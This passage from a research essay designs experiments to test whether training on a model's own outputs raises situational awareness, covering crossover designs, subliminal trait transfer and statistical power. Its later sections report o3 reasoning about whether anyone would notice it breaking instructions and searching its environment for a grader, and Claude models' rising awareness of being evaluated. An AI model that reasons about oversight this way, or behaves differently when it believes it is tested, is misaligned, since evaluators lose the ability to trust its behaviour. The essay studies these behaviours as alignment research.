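If X and Z are trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, they will write with similar style and quality, so few other differences need controlling. But each will also fit the other's data quite well, so the own-author effect will be small. Suppose the effect is 0.04 for models from two companies and 0.004 for two seeds, and that s is 0.02. With one run per cell, the first effect would be two standard errors from zero. The second would need a hundred runs per cell to be that far from zero.

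Models from different families have the opposite problem, because their answers differ in quality, style and length, as well as in how well they fit the recipient. The crossover removes only the effects of these differences that are equal for both recipients. If X can learn from a style and Z can't, for example, that effect remains.

A reasonable compromise is to run one pretraining recipe with two seeds, then post-train each model on a different assistant's answers. The models would have similar abilities but recognisably different habits. Before the experimental training, the experimenter should measure how much less probability each model assigns to the other's text than to its own, since nominally different models can be too similar. Tang and colleagues found that some published models were not started from different random weights, as they were supposed to be, and had to retrain two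 of them.

### Quality, length and style

A model may learn more from correct answers than from wrong ones, so a difference in quality between the two authors' answers can look like an own-author effect. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only correct answers from each author. In an experiment on self-knowledge, this would remove the most useful evidence, which is the model's own mistakes. It's better to match the numbers of right and wrong answers on every prompt. If X answers a question correctly in five of eight attempts and Z in seven of eight, the experimenter can keep five correct answers and one wrong one from each.

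Length is easier to control. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the experimenter can pair answers of nearly equal length and then check that the arms train on the same total number of tokens.

Style is harder to match, because a familiar style is part of what makes data fit a model. One control is an extra arm in which Z writes the answers while imitating samples of X's writing. If X gains as much from the imitations as from its own text, the familiar style was enough to produce the gain. This control is better than having a third model rewrite all the answers, which would remove X's authorship as well as the difference in style.

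### The amount of information in a reward

A pass/fail score tells the recipient more when the outcome is uncertain. If an author passes with probability p, each score carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when an author passes half the time and about 0.47 bits when it passes 90% of the time. Matching right and wrong answers on every prompt removes this difference too.

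The arms differ much more if they use different training methods. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out, a model that gets a bad score on an arithmetic problem learns that its answer was wrong, but not whether it got the order of operations wrong or miscalculated. A model that imitates worked solutions gets a target for every token. If one arm used reinforcement learning on its own answers and the other imitated someone else's, we would learn little about the effect of authorship by comparing them.

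Models trained with the same method on the same number of tokens can still learn different amounts. Talaei and colleagues used one loss and changed only who wrote the text. On questions about recent Wikipedia articles, training on the teacher's text reached 78% accuracy with roughly a fifth of the tokens needed when training on the student's own text, although the student's text gave better final results. The student wrote without the document, and after a few words it tended to drift into generic prose, where the teacher had little to correct. On chemistry questions, the teacher's predictions differed from the student's 3.3 times as much in the first quarter of the student's answers as in the last quarter.

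So an experiment that stopped early could favour the other author's data, and one that stopped late could favour the recipient's own, even if both affect self-knowledge equally. The experimenter should record how much each arm's weights and answers have changed, and compare the arms at several points in training.

Talaei and colleagues' method can also vary authorship by degrees. The student writes each token unless its prediction differs from the teacher's by more than a threshold τ, in which case the teacher writes it. Raising τ increases the student's share of the tokens from almost none to nearly all. An experimenter could use Z as the second writer and check whether X's situational awareness falls steadily as Z writes more.

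### Matching likelihood

A model normally finds its own text more probable than other people's. If π_X and π_Z are the probabilities that the two models give to answers, X's average surprise is H(π_X) for its own answers and

H(π_Z) + KL(π_Z‖π_X)

for Z's, where H is entropy and KL is the divergence introduced earlier. The KL term measures how badly Z's answers fit X. Unfamiliar text can change X more and make it forget more, which is one reason to remove the difference.

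To match likelihood, the experimenter samples many answers to each prompt from both X and Z and keeps pairs, one answer from each, that are about equally probable per token. All four runs must use the same pairs, or differences in data quality won't cancel. The two answers in each pair must therefore be about equally probable under X, and also under Z. Few pairs will meet both conditions, and those that do will be unusual, because they will combine atypical answers from X with answers from Z that resemble X's, and vice versa.

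This is a serious problem because likelihood is the most direct measure of the fit that the hypothesis is about. Suppose training on its own text increases a model's self-knowledge entirely because the text is familiar. Matching would then reduce the own-author effect to zero, even though the hypothesis was correct. It would be like testing whether exercise lowers blood pressure by comparing only people with the same heart fitness. There is some reason to expect this, since the lower entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey found when models read their own text looks largely like a response to familiar wording. If so, matching would remove the cue that could mark a text as the model's own.

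Leaving likelihood unmatched is also unsatisfactory, because ordinary forgetting could then produce the effect. The experimenter should report results both with and without likelihood matching, using the same prompts and the same number of answers.

| Without matching | With matching | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | About as large | Something besides familiar wording, such as seeing its own mistakes |
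| Positive | Near zero | Familiar wording, or the loss of the most informative answers in matching |
| Near zero | Near zero | No own-author effect large enough for this experiment to detect |

Two additions would help interpret the middle row. One is an arm trained on a random subset of the original answers, the same size as the matched set, to show how much of the drop comes from having less data. The other is a set of trivia questions. If the unmatched own-author effect is as large on trivia as on situational awareness, reduced forgetting is the more likely explanation.

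### Hidden traits and model names

Matching everything that a reader can see in the data may still not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
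2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. A student trains on the remaining answers, without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The student often names the cat as its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by shared initialisation, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. They showed theoretically that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs on any subject moves such a student towards the teacher in general.

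Tang and colleagues have since found that shared initialisation isn't necessary, although it can make a large difference. In their experiments on Pythia models with 160 million parameters, the student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student in 97% of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, and in 19% when they differed in both initial weights and order of training data. Among those runs, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when the two came from the same model and 0.8 when they differed. Reading the data wouldn't have revealed the signal. In Pythia, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers still transferred 40–92% of the preference.

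If situational awareness can pass between models in this way, it will distort the comparison of authors. Suppose X and Z share a base model, and X becomes more aware as it trains on its own answers. X's answers to mathematics problems might then pass some of this awareness to Z, which would raise Z's score after training on X's answers and make the own-author effect look too small. The effect could also look too large if an early checkpoint of X trains on answers from a later, more aware checkpoint and picks up awareness that Z can't.

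The experimenter could use a harmless trait as a tracer, by training a fondness for owls into each author beforehand and testing the yoked recipients for it afterwards. If Z starts to favour owls after training only on X's mathematics, X's data can pass on traits unrelated to its content. This is only a rough warning that situational awareness might also transfer, because traits differ in how well they transfer. The test should also go beyond asking for a favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that many students answered that question with "Qwen", the model's name, yet brought up their teacher's favourite animal in everyday answers such as short stories.

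Training settings also affect how much transfers from teacher to student. Many researchers save memory by training a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to frozen weights, whose *rank* limits how many independent changes it can make. Nief and colleagues reported that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. Full training reduces the risk, but transfer returns with enough distinct examples, and Tang and colleagues found some in Pythia under full training.

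Nief and colleagues also showed that names in the prompt can affect the result, a finding that doesn't depend on the dispute over rank. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with the standard prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" at the top of every example. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. Putting Claude's name in the prompt instead raised the figure to 74.4%, while the prompt "You are helpful" gave 13.2%. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

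A name that occurs throughout training can thus become a trigger for whatever the model learned alongside it. If X's answers mention X and Z's answers mention Z, a test that addresses each model by name could favour models trained on their own data for this reason alone. Deleting every answer that names a model or company removes part of the problem. All four runs should also use the same prompt, which should contain no name, and the experimenter should repeat the final test with several prompts.

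### Data from older versions of the recipient

Varying the age of the data tests fit on a finer scale than comparing X with Z, which treats fit as all or nothing. At each step of training, the recipient learns from answers it wrote k steps earlier, with k set to, say, 0, 100, 500 or 2,000 in different arms. The recipient starts partway through a longer run so that older versions exist. If fit matters, situational awareness should fall as k rises, especially the recipient's knowledge of its current pattern of mistakes.

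Older versions may write worse answers, so Z should train on each set as well. The gap between X and Z includes any general difference in how well they learn, but that difference stays the same however old the data are. The feedback hypothesis predicts that the gap shrinks as the data get older, while the data-content hypothesis predicts no change if the sets contain equal information.

The age of the training data may also affect how fast the model learns its main task, and older data can sometimes help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse a simple learner that chooses among K actions and collects new data once every S updates. S = 1 is fully on-policy. If the learner starts with a small probability x of choosing the best action, the on-policy version stays near worse actions for at least order x^−(K−1) updates. With S of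 order 1/x, the learner gets close to the best action within order (1/x) log(1/x) updates. For three actions and x = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 updates for the on-policy version and about 460 for the version with older data. The proof covers an idealised learner with exact average updates, so these numbers won't carry over to a language model. But the result shows that an arm with older data could become better at its task and score higher on situational awareness for that reason. The arms should therefore be compared at equal reward as well as after equal numbers of updates.

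The effect of varied data can also be mistaken for the effect of fresh data. In one variant of Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment, the active network kept learning but went back to its earlier weights after every million moves, so the data came from many slightly different players. The passive network did better on these data than on data from one frozen player. Every arm should therefore use data from the same number of past model versions.

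Subliminal learning could also confound the comparison. An old version of X shares its starting weights with the recipient, so training on its answers may make the recipient more like that older, less aware version. This would lower the recipient's score as k rises, even if feedback played no role. An extra arm that imitates the old answers, without scores or environment responses, would give an estimate of this effect.

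### Shuffled consequences

The last test is the shuffled control adapted from Tomaszewski's experiment. The experimenter swaps a coding agent's error messages between attempts at similar problems, so each message no longer matches the program above it.

If the agent goes on to fix the bug, the rest of a transcript with a swapped message does not make sense, because the agent seems to repair a fault that nobody reported. The simplest solution is to end every transcript at the first message, including in the intact arm. The reward should stay with the original program so that the experiment changes only one part of the loop. The model must also be trained to predict the messages. Otherwise, shuffling them would not affect the update, because nothing after them is left to learn.

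To separate a loss of self-knowledge from the damage that shuffling does to coding ability, the experimenter can run the whole crossover a second time with shuffled data. Suppose the scores fall to 0.56 for X on X, 0.52 for X on Z, 0.53 for Z on Z and 0.55 for Z on X. The own-author effect is now

½ [ (0.56 − 0.52) + (0.53 − 0.55) ] = 0.01

compared with 0.04 for the intact data. All four scores fell, as they would if the models had merely become worse at coding, but the models trained on their own data lost more. In this example, 0.03 of the own-author effect depended on seeing what the model's own actions led to. If the effect had stayed at 0.04, familiar wording would be a better explanation than feedback from the environment.

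## Varying both factors in one experiment

Feedback may teach a model what it is only if the model has already read about language models. In that case, a crossover would show an own-author effect in models pretrained on ordinary web text but not in models pretrained on filtered text. An experimenter who tested only the filtered-text models would wrongly reject the feedback hypothesis, and one who tested only the web-text models wouldn't discover that the effect depends on the pretraining text.

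Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a dependence of this kind in arithmetic. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems, in which the same sum can appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the share of pretraining data that used a second type of story, always in problems with only two operations. When the share was 0% or 0.1%, the gains from reinforcement learning did not carry over to the second type of story, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used it. At 1%, they carried over even to problems with twenty operations. The threshold for a concept like "language model" could be quite different, but the result suggests that a filter that misses a small share of the relevant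 text may leave enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

Conversely, filtering might matter only until on-policy training begins. A coding model that has read nothing about AI could still learn from its own sessions that something checks its work after each attempt. Tice and colleagues stopped training after DPO, so they couldn't see whether reinforcement learning would close the remaining gap between their filtered and unfiltered models.

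### The four main arms

To detect either dependence, the experimenter has to try every combination of text and author, which makes a two-by-two factorial design.

| | Trains on its own answers | Trains on another model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pretraining text | Text about AI and feedback | Text about AI only |
| Filtered pretraining text | Feedback only | Neither |

Each cell contains equal numbers of the two recipients from the crossover, X and Z. The filtered row needs its own X and Z, both pretrained on filtered text. If an ordinary model wrote the "other" answers in that row, remarks such as "as an AI language model" would get back into the data.

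The models in all arms should train on the same automatically graded task, such as writing short programs, and learn both to earn reward and to predict the error messages.

### Taking the information out of the reward

The four arms can't fully separate feedback from reward selection, because a model may learn about its own abilities from reward only when it makes the attempts itself. Two more arms, one for each author, can test this in the natural-text condition.

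Shuffling the rewards among the answers to each prompt is a better control than deleting them, because deleting them would make the average update from a model's own answers zero. Suppose three of eight answers pass. The experimenter gives the three rewards to three answers chosen at random, so each answer has a 3/8 chance of a reward whatever it contains. The group's mean reward is also 3/8, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero, but the advantages are the same size as with the true rewards.

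A related result comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, who prove that coin-flip rewards can't tell a model which answers are correct. If R is the reward, C the correctness of the answer, X the prompt and H the history of training, then

I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where I is mutual information. Their proof imagines replacing the program that checks the answers with any other program. Nothing in training consults the checker, so the run unfolds with the same probabilities. The argument applies equally to other properties of an answer, such as whether it mentions a test.

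However, models can change a great deal under random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, though Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each update in many algorithms, may favour answers the model was already likely to give, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to benchmark questions in Qwen's training data and finds no meaningful improvement on freshly generated calculations. But Mao and colleagues found gains on synthetic problems, so memorised questions can't be the whole explanation.

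If situational awareness rose under shuffled rewards, selection by reward couldn't be the cause, but feedback might not be either, because training might only have brought out what the model had learned from text. The other-author arm controls for this. The feedback hypothesis predicts a larger rise when the model trains on its own answers than when it trains on another author's, while the data-content hypothesis predicts equal rises.

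The instructions in the training prompts for these arms could also affect the results. Mao and colleagues replaced mathematics questions with random tokens and trained a checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy, although the average run got slightly worse. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. An instruction that mentions an AI or an evaluation could similarly affect a test of situational awareness, so the training prompts should mention neither.

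### Predictions for four outcomes

The table covers the four outcomes to measure after on-policy training. "Own" and "other" refer to who wrote the answers.

| Outcome | Feedback hypothesis | Data-content hypothesis | Reward-selection explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about AI | Higher with natural text; own and other equal | Higher with natural text; own and other equal | Higher with natural text; own and other equal |
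| Self-location | Own higher, perhaps only with natural text; the gap survives shuffled rewards | Higher with natural text; own and other equal | Rises only where it helps earn true rewards; own and other about equal |
| Privileged access | Own higher with either kind of text; the gap survives shuffled rewards | Own and other equal | Own higher with true rewards; no gap with shuffled ones |
| Test-dependent behaviour | Own higher, mainly with natural text; the gap survives shuffled rewards | Higher with natural text; own and other equal | Rises with true rewards for both authors, but not with shuffled ones |

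The questions about facts can't distinguish between the explanations, but they test whether the filter worked. The best main outcome is privileged access, measured after subtracting other models' gains in predicting the same answers. A model's recognition of its own text is a weaker choice at the sizes researchers can afford to pretrain, because the smallest models showed almost none of the entropy gap that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured.

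### A worked example

Here are invented average scores for self-location, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| | Own answers | Other's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text, true rewards | 58 | 50 |
| Filtered text, true rewards | 42 | 40 |
| Natural text, shuffled rewards | 55 | 49 |

The first two rows give the main effects of author and text, and the interaction between them:

author effect = (58 + 42)/2 − (50 + 40)/2 = 5
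text effect = (58 + 50)/2 − (42 + 40)/2 = 13
interaction = (58 − 50) − (42 − 40) = 6

The average author effect of 5 points describes neither kind of model well, because training a model on its own answers adds 8 points with natural text and only 2 with filtered text. If these differences are larger than chance would produce, they support a limited form of the feedback hypothesis, in which feedback helps a model apply to itself what it has read. They would also be evidence against a strict data-content hypothesis, which predicts no author effect with either kind of text. Shuffling the rewards reduces the 8-point gap only to 6, so reward selection can't explain most of it.

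An interaction can also come from the scale of the test, because feedback has less room to show an effect if the filtered models are close to guessing. One check is to repeat the calculation with odds. In this example, using a model's own answers multiplies the odds of a correct response by 1.38 with natural text and by 1.09 with filtered text, so the interaction remains.

Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in midtraining, on both checkpoints' answers with the same random rewards. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points in arithmetic from its own answers and 2.9 from the later one's. The later checkpoint gained 13.7 from its own and 4.5 from the earlier one's. The ordinary average gain is 7.2 points for own answers and 3.7 for the other's. But if the effects of author and recipient multiply, the geometric mean is appropriate,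 and it is 2.9 for own answers and 3.6 for the other's. Whether own answers appear to help more depends on which average is used, so the experimenter has to choose one before seeing the scores.

### How many training runs

Suppose repeated runs of one arm have a standard deviation σ of 3 points, and the experiment should detect a true effect δ of 5 points. With n runs per cell, each main effect compares 2n runs with 2n others and has a standard error of σ/√n. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* explains that medical statisticians call this analysis "at the margins". The advantage is that every run contributes to both main effects. The interaction adds and subtracts four separate cell means, so its standard error is twice as large, 2σ/√n.

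For an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a two-sided 5% test, the effect has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Therefore

main effect: n = (2.80 × 3/5)² ≈ 2.8, or 3 runs per cell
interaction: n = (2.80 × 6/5)² ≈ 11.3, or 12 runs per cell

That makes 12 runs for the main effects and 48 for the interaction, before adding the shuffled-reward arms. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* warns that factorial trials in medicine can also need four times the sample of a two-arm trial because of interactions. In the worked example, 4 runs per cell would give standard errors of 1.5 for the author effect and 3.0 for the interaction. The author effect of 5 would be clear, but the interaction of 6 would be only two standard errors from zero.

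With so few runs, the normal approximation overstates the chance of detecting an effect. Its threshold of 1.96 assumes that the true spread is known, but the experimenter has to estimate it from the same runs. With 3 runs per cell, that estimate has 8 degrees of freedom (12 runs minus 4 cell means). The correct threshold from the t distribution is then 2.31, and the chance of detecting a 5-point effect falls to about 71%. With 4 runs per cell, the chance is above 80% again, and the runs can be split evenly between X and Z. For the interaction, 12 runs per cell are still enough.

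With only five runs per group, identical algorithms can appear to differ. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same reinforcement learning code on a simulated running task and found a significant difference (p = 0.031).

#### Is 3 points a realistic spread?

The assumed standard deviation is a reasonable starting guess. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations over three training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model were between 1 and 3 points, but one on coding was 6.9. With a standard deviation that large, the experiment would need 15 runs per cell for a main effect and 60 for the interaction.

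How much results vary between seeds depends heavily on the test. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that three 3-billion-parameter models pretrained with different seeds differed by at most 0.5 points on an average of ordinary benchmarks, but by 1.6 points on a grammar test. Smaller models aren't necessarily more consistent. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order.

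Asking more questions doesn't replace more runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variation that researchers usually report. Tice and colleagues' error bars, for instance, reflect only eight ways of wording and ordering the questions. But too few questions can also be a problem. In the earlier example, with 1,000 questions per figure, privileged access had a standard error of about 3.1 points after subtracting other models' gains. That would use up the whole 3 points even before counting any difference between runs.

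A pilot on the actual outcome is therefore necessary. Colas and colleagues show that five pilot runs could plausibly underestimate the spread enough that an experimenter plans 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

The shuffled-reward arms need their own pilot, because random rewards can produce very different results from run to run. At one early midtraining checkpoint, Mao and colleagues' eight random-reward runs ended with accuracies from 2.5% to 77.5%, a standard deviation of about 33 points. Their four runs with true rewards all ended between 98.5% and 100%. If situational awareness varied as much as arithmetic accuracy did, the formula for a main effect would give about 340 runs per cell. It will probably vary less, but a standard deviation of 3 points is not a safe assumption for these arms.

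### Sharing base models between arms

Pretraining takes the most compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 H100 hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 chip), so pretraining a separate model for each of 16 runs would take 320,000 hours. Instead, the experimenter can pretrain X and Z once on each kind of text, then copy each of the four base models into both author arms. This takes 80,000 hours, plus the on-policy training.

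Copying also makes the author comparison more precise, because a base model that happens to be unusually good raises the scores in both author arms equally. Suppose that the variance of 9 between complete runs consists of 5 from pretraining and 4 from later training. With four runs per cell, the standard errors are:

| | Separate pretraining for every run | Two base models per kind of text |
|---|---|---|
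| Author effect | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Text effect | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The text effect becomes less certain because it now compares two base models with two others, however many copies each has. With 2 degrees of freedom, the significance threshold is 4.30 standard errors, so the text effect would have to exceed about 10.5 points.

Estimating the interaction also requires more than two base models per kind of text, because feedback may help some base models more than others. The 12 runs in each cell could come from six base models per kind of text, with two copies of each in each author arm. This would require 12 pretraining runs, or 240,000 hours, compared with 960,000 hours if each of the 48 runs had its own base model.

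The experiment could copy the text arms too, using less compute, by adding AI text only in midtraining. That stage was one-eleventh of Tice and colleagues' training, so a copy would take very roughly 1,800 hours. The experiment would then test the effect of adding AI text late in training.

Every repeat should also use a new stream of answers. *Learning When to Think* (2026) crossed two data collectors with two learners on simulated robot tasks. Changing both raised reward by 0.085 to 0.098 more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone, with standard errors of 0.015 to 0.018 over five learner seeds. But each collector produced only one dataset, so those errors don't include variation between datasets from the same collector.

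### Rules to fix before training

The experimenter should check task performance before looking at any situational awareness score, because greater ability or less forgetting could also raise that score. One stricter rule than finding no significant difference is to require that the 90% confidence interval for the difference in task performance lie entirely between −2 and +2 points. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment would find none in almost any comparison.

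The experimenter should run this check on several abilities separately. The filtered and unfiltered models of Tice and colleagues were nearly equal on average but differed by 5 points on a benchmark about the letters in words, a gap as large as the effect this experiment is meant to detect. If the arms fail the check, the experimenter should compare them at checkpoints with equal performance and treat the result as provisional.

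The experimenter also has to fix the scoring method and the time of measurement in advance. Of Mao and colleagues' 96 random-reward runs from midtraining checkpoints, 15 ended with at least 50% accuracy in arithmetic, but 35 reached that level at some evaluation during training. All 15 fell below 50% when the scorer also required the answer in the requested format. Choosing the best checkpoint or the more lenient scorer afterwards could therefore create a spurious effect. The experimenter should also report every run, and exclude one from the analysis only for a fault that can be identified without its situational awareness score, such as a crashed grader. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty small pretraining runs, found mostly consistent training but also some outliers.

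Testing four outcomes gives four chances of a false positive. The simplest protection is to name one main test, the author effect on privileged access, and use the 5% level only for that. If all four outcomes count equally, the Bonferroni correction that Colas and colleagues recommend divides the 5% by four. The requirement then rises to just over 4 runs per cell for a main effect and just over 16 for an interaction, even before the t correction.

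The experiment needs a separate criterion for claiming a null result. Suppose an author effect below 2 points would be too small to matter. The experimenter can then claim a null result only if the 90% interval lies between −2 and +2. With 12 runs per cell, the interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate within about half a point of zero would qualify. With 4 runs per cell, the interval extends more than 2.5 points either side, so the experiment could find an effect but could not support a null result.

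Finally, the experimenter should write down what each result would mean:

- **Feedback:** the author effect on privileged access is positive, and the gap between own and other answers remains with shuffled rewards.
- **Reward selection:** the author effect is positive with true rewards, the gap meets the definition of a null result with shuffled ones, and the difference between the two gaps is itself significant.
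- **Data content:** the author effect is null on all three outcomes other than facts, while natural text clearly raises self-location or test-dependent behaviour.
- **Filter failure:** the filtered models know as much about AI as the others, so the experiment can't test the effect of text.
- **Undecided:** anything else, including an author effect whose interval contains both zero and 5 points.

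## Frontier reinforcement learning runs and the missing comparisons

Outside researchers can't rerun the training of a frontier model, so most of what we know about such runs comes from the companies. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tested checkpoints of the reasoning model o3 from reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. On a set of alignment tests, the rate at which o3's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training tasks included no alignment scenarios.

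### Metagaming in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya treat these remarks as one kind of "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. In one test, o3 considered whether anyone would notice that it had broken an instruction not to write code. In another, it wondered whether hidden tests would run on its program after it was submitted. A model can reason this way without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and o3 often used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably.

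Remarks about alignment tests stayed at zero on capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks, so o3 hadn't simply learned to call everything an alignment test. This doesn't show that o3 was unaware of being tested on those tasks, because calling them alignment tests would have been a mistake. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both alignment and capability tests.

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention a test. If every thousand tokens of reasoning has the same chance q of containing such a remark, the share of runs with at least one remark in L thousand tokens is

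1 − (1 − q)^L

Length alone could raise this share from 2% to 20.6% only if the reasoning became about 11 times as long (ln(0.794)/ln(0.98) ≈ 11). In a test called Log Falsification, which tempts the model to record false readings, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. They didn't control the length, so longer reasoning may still have contributed in other tests.

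Their most informative check reversed an incentive. In the original version of a question-answering test, the prompt states that o3 is being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold will block its deployment. In the reversed version, a score below the threshold blocks deployment. The rate of evaluation awareness rose significantly over training in the original version but not in the reversed one, across many possible definitions of the term. Both prompts state that o3 is being evaluated, so recognizing the test can't explain the difference. The prompts differ in that doing well conflicts with being deployed only in the original.

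### Why this favours reward selection

The result makes more sense if reward had strengthened a habit of working out what a task really requires, because that habit is most useful when the instructions conflict. If reinforcement learning had only given o3 more knowledge of its situation, one might expect it to talk about evaluation more in both versions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming is broadly useful for earning reward, and that large reinforcement learning runs on capable models might therefore converge on it. Consistent with this, o3 reasoned about "reward" more often as training went on, and sometimes searched its environment for a grader.

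The vocabulary of o3's reasoning is also suggestive. During training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer more often to whatever was overseeing or scoring the model. o3 also used "Redwood" as a loose label for anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment, apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In five of the tests, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The name presumably came from text that o3 had read, while the odd use of "scoreboard" grew during reinforcement learning. This is roughly what one would expect under the reward-selection explanation, in which the information comes from text and reward affects how much the model uses it.

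However, the reversed test changed the incentive in the prompt, not the reward in training, and covered only one scenario. Also, a model that had gained self-knowledge through feedback might mention it only when it mattered. A direct test would have to examine or shuffle the training rewards. Successful reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task) stayed very rare during this period. If metagaming did earn o3 more reward, it probably did so by helping the model meet requirements that the task hadn't stated.

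The study also doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data, because no other model was trained on o3's rollouts (its complete attempts at the training tasks). OpenAI would have needed to train a model with different weights on the same rollouts and scores. If that model had started metagaming as often as o3 did, this would suggest that a model doesn't need to generate the rollouts itself for training to have this effect. The feedback hypothesis predicts that metagaming would increase less in that model than in o3.

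It isn't clear that o3 learned anything about its circumstances. When researchers later asked the model to distinguish real transcripts from evaluations, its accuracy did not improve significantly over this period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this as a possible sign that o3 became more likely to mention tests without getting better at recognising them. I think this is the biggest obstacle to using the rise from 2% to 20.6% as evidence for the feedback hypothesis, which is about what a model knows as well as its tendency to say it.

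Later training changed the rate of metagaming again, in different directions on different tests. Between the late capabilities checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs in Log Falsification, barely changed in an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the question-answering test. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether o3 metagames less in Log Falsification or only writes about it less. Metagaming has also increased during OpenAI's more recent reinforcement learning runs.

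### What Anthropic changed, and what happened

Anthropic's evidence comes from its system cards, which describe how it trained and tested each new model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reported that verbalised evaluation awareness increased over training. Anthropic suspected that the cause was its harmlessness training, which it had expanded to cover behaviour broadly similar to some of what the tests measured. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time without prompting, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked it to classify scenarios as tests or real use, it did about as well as earlier models. As with o3, the models differed more in how often they mentioned being evaluated than in how well they could recognise it.

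Anthropic also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features, to compare an early snapshot from post-training with the final model. Features that respond to fake or suspicious content became more active on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaviour, but hardly changed on ordinary documents. The increase appeared even when the researchers measured only the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't have caused it. Anthropic suggests that the ability to recognise tests may have been present near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more salient.

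These measurements are better evidence than counts of remarks because they don't depend on what the model puts into words. But the scenarios that gave the clearest result closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, so the features may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of scenario.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, its next large model, the company removed categories of training environments and data that it thought were making evaluation awareness worse. It never trained Opus 4.5 on agent scenarios that tempt a model into serious misbehaviour, and it added nothing to discourage awareness directly. An early snapshot mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but the rate rose during training to a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's.

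Anthropic hypothesizes that another part of the training caused at least some of this rise. The company had trained Opus 4.5 to consider why a user might be asking, to help it respond thoughtfully to difficult requests. One reason for a strange request is that someone is testing the model.

The early drop suggests that the choice of training scenarios matters, and the later rise shows that removing the suspected ones wasn't enough. Under the feedback hypothesis, awareness could have returned because the model went on learning from its own outputs, but Anthropic's explanation predicts the same return. To decide between them, Anthropic would have needed a second copy of Opus 4.5 that skipped the training on users' motives but had the rest of its reinforcement learning. Instead, we can only compare two different models, and Anthropic changed several things at once between them.

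Anthropic found that inhibiting Opus 4.5's internal representations of evaluation made it misbehave only slightly more, and in only a few settings. It judged that awareness affected behaviour noticeably less than in Sonnet 4.5, but warned that the two sets of experiments weren't directly comparable. If this is right, the changes to training may have reduced the effect of awareness on behaviour without reducing how often the model mentioned that awareness.

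### Newer models and conflicting measures

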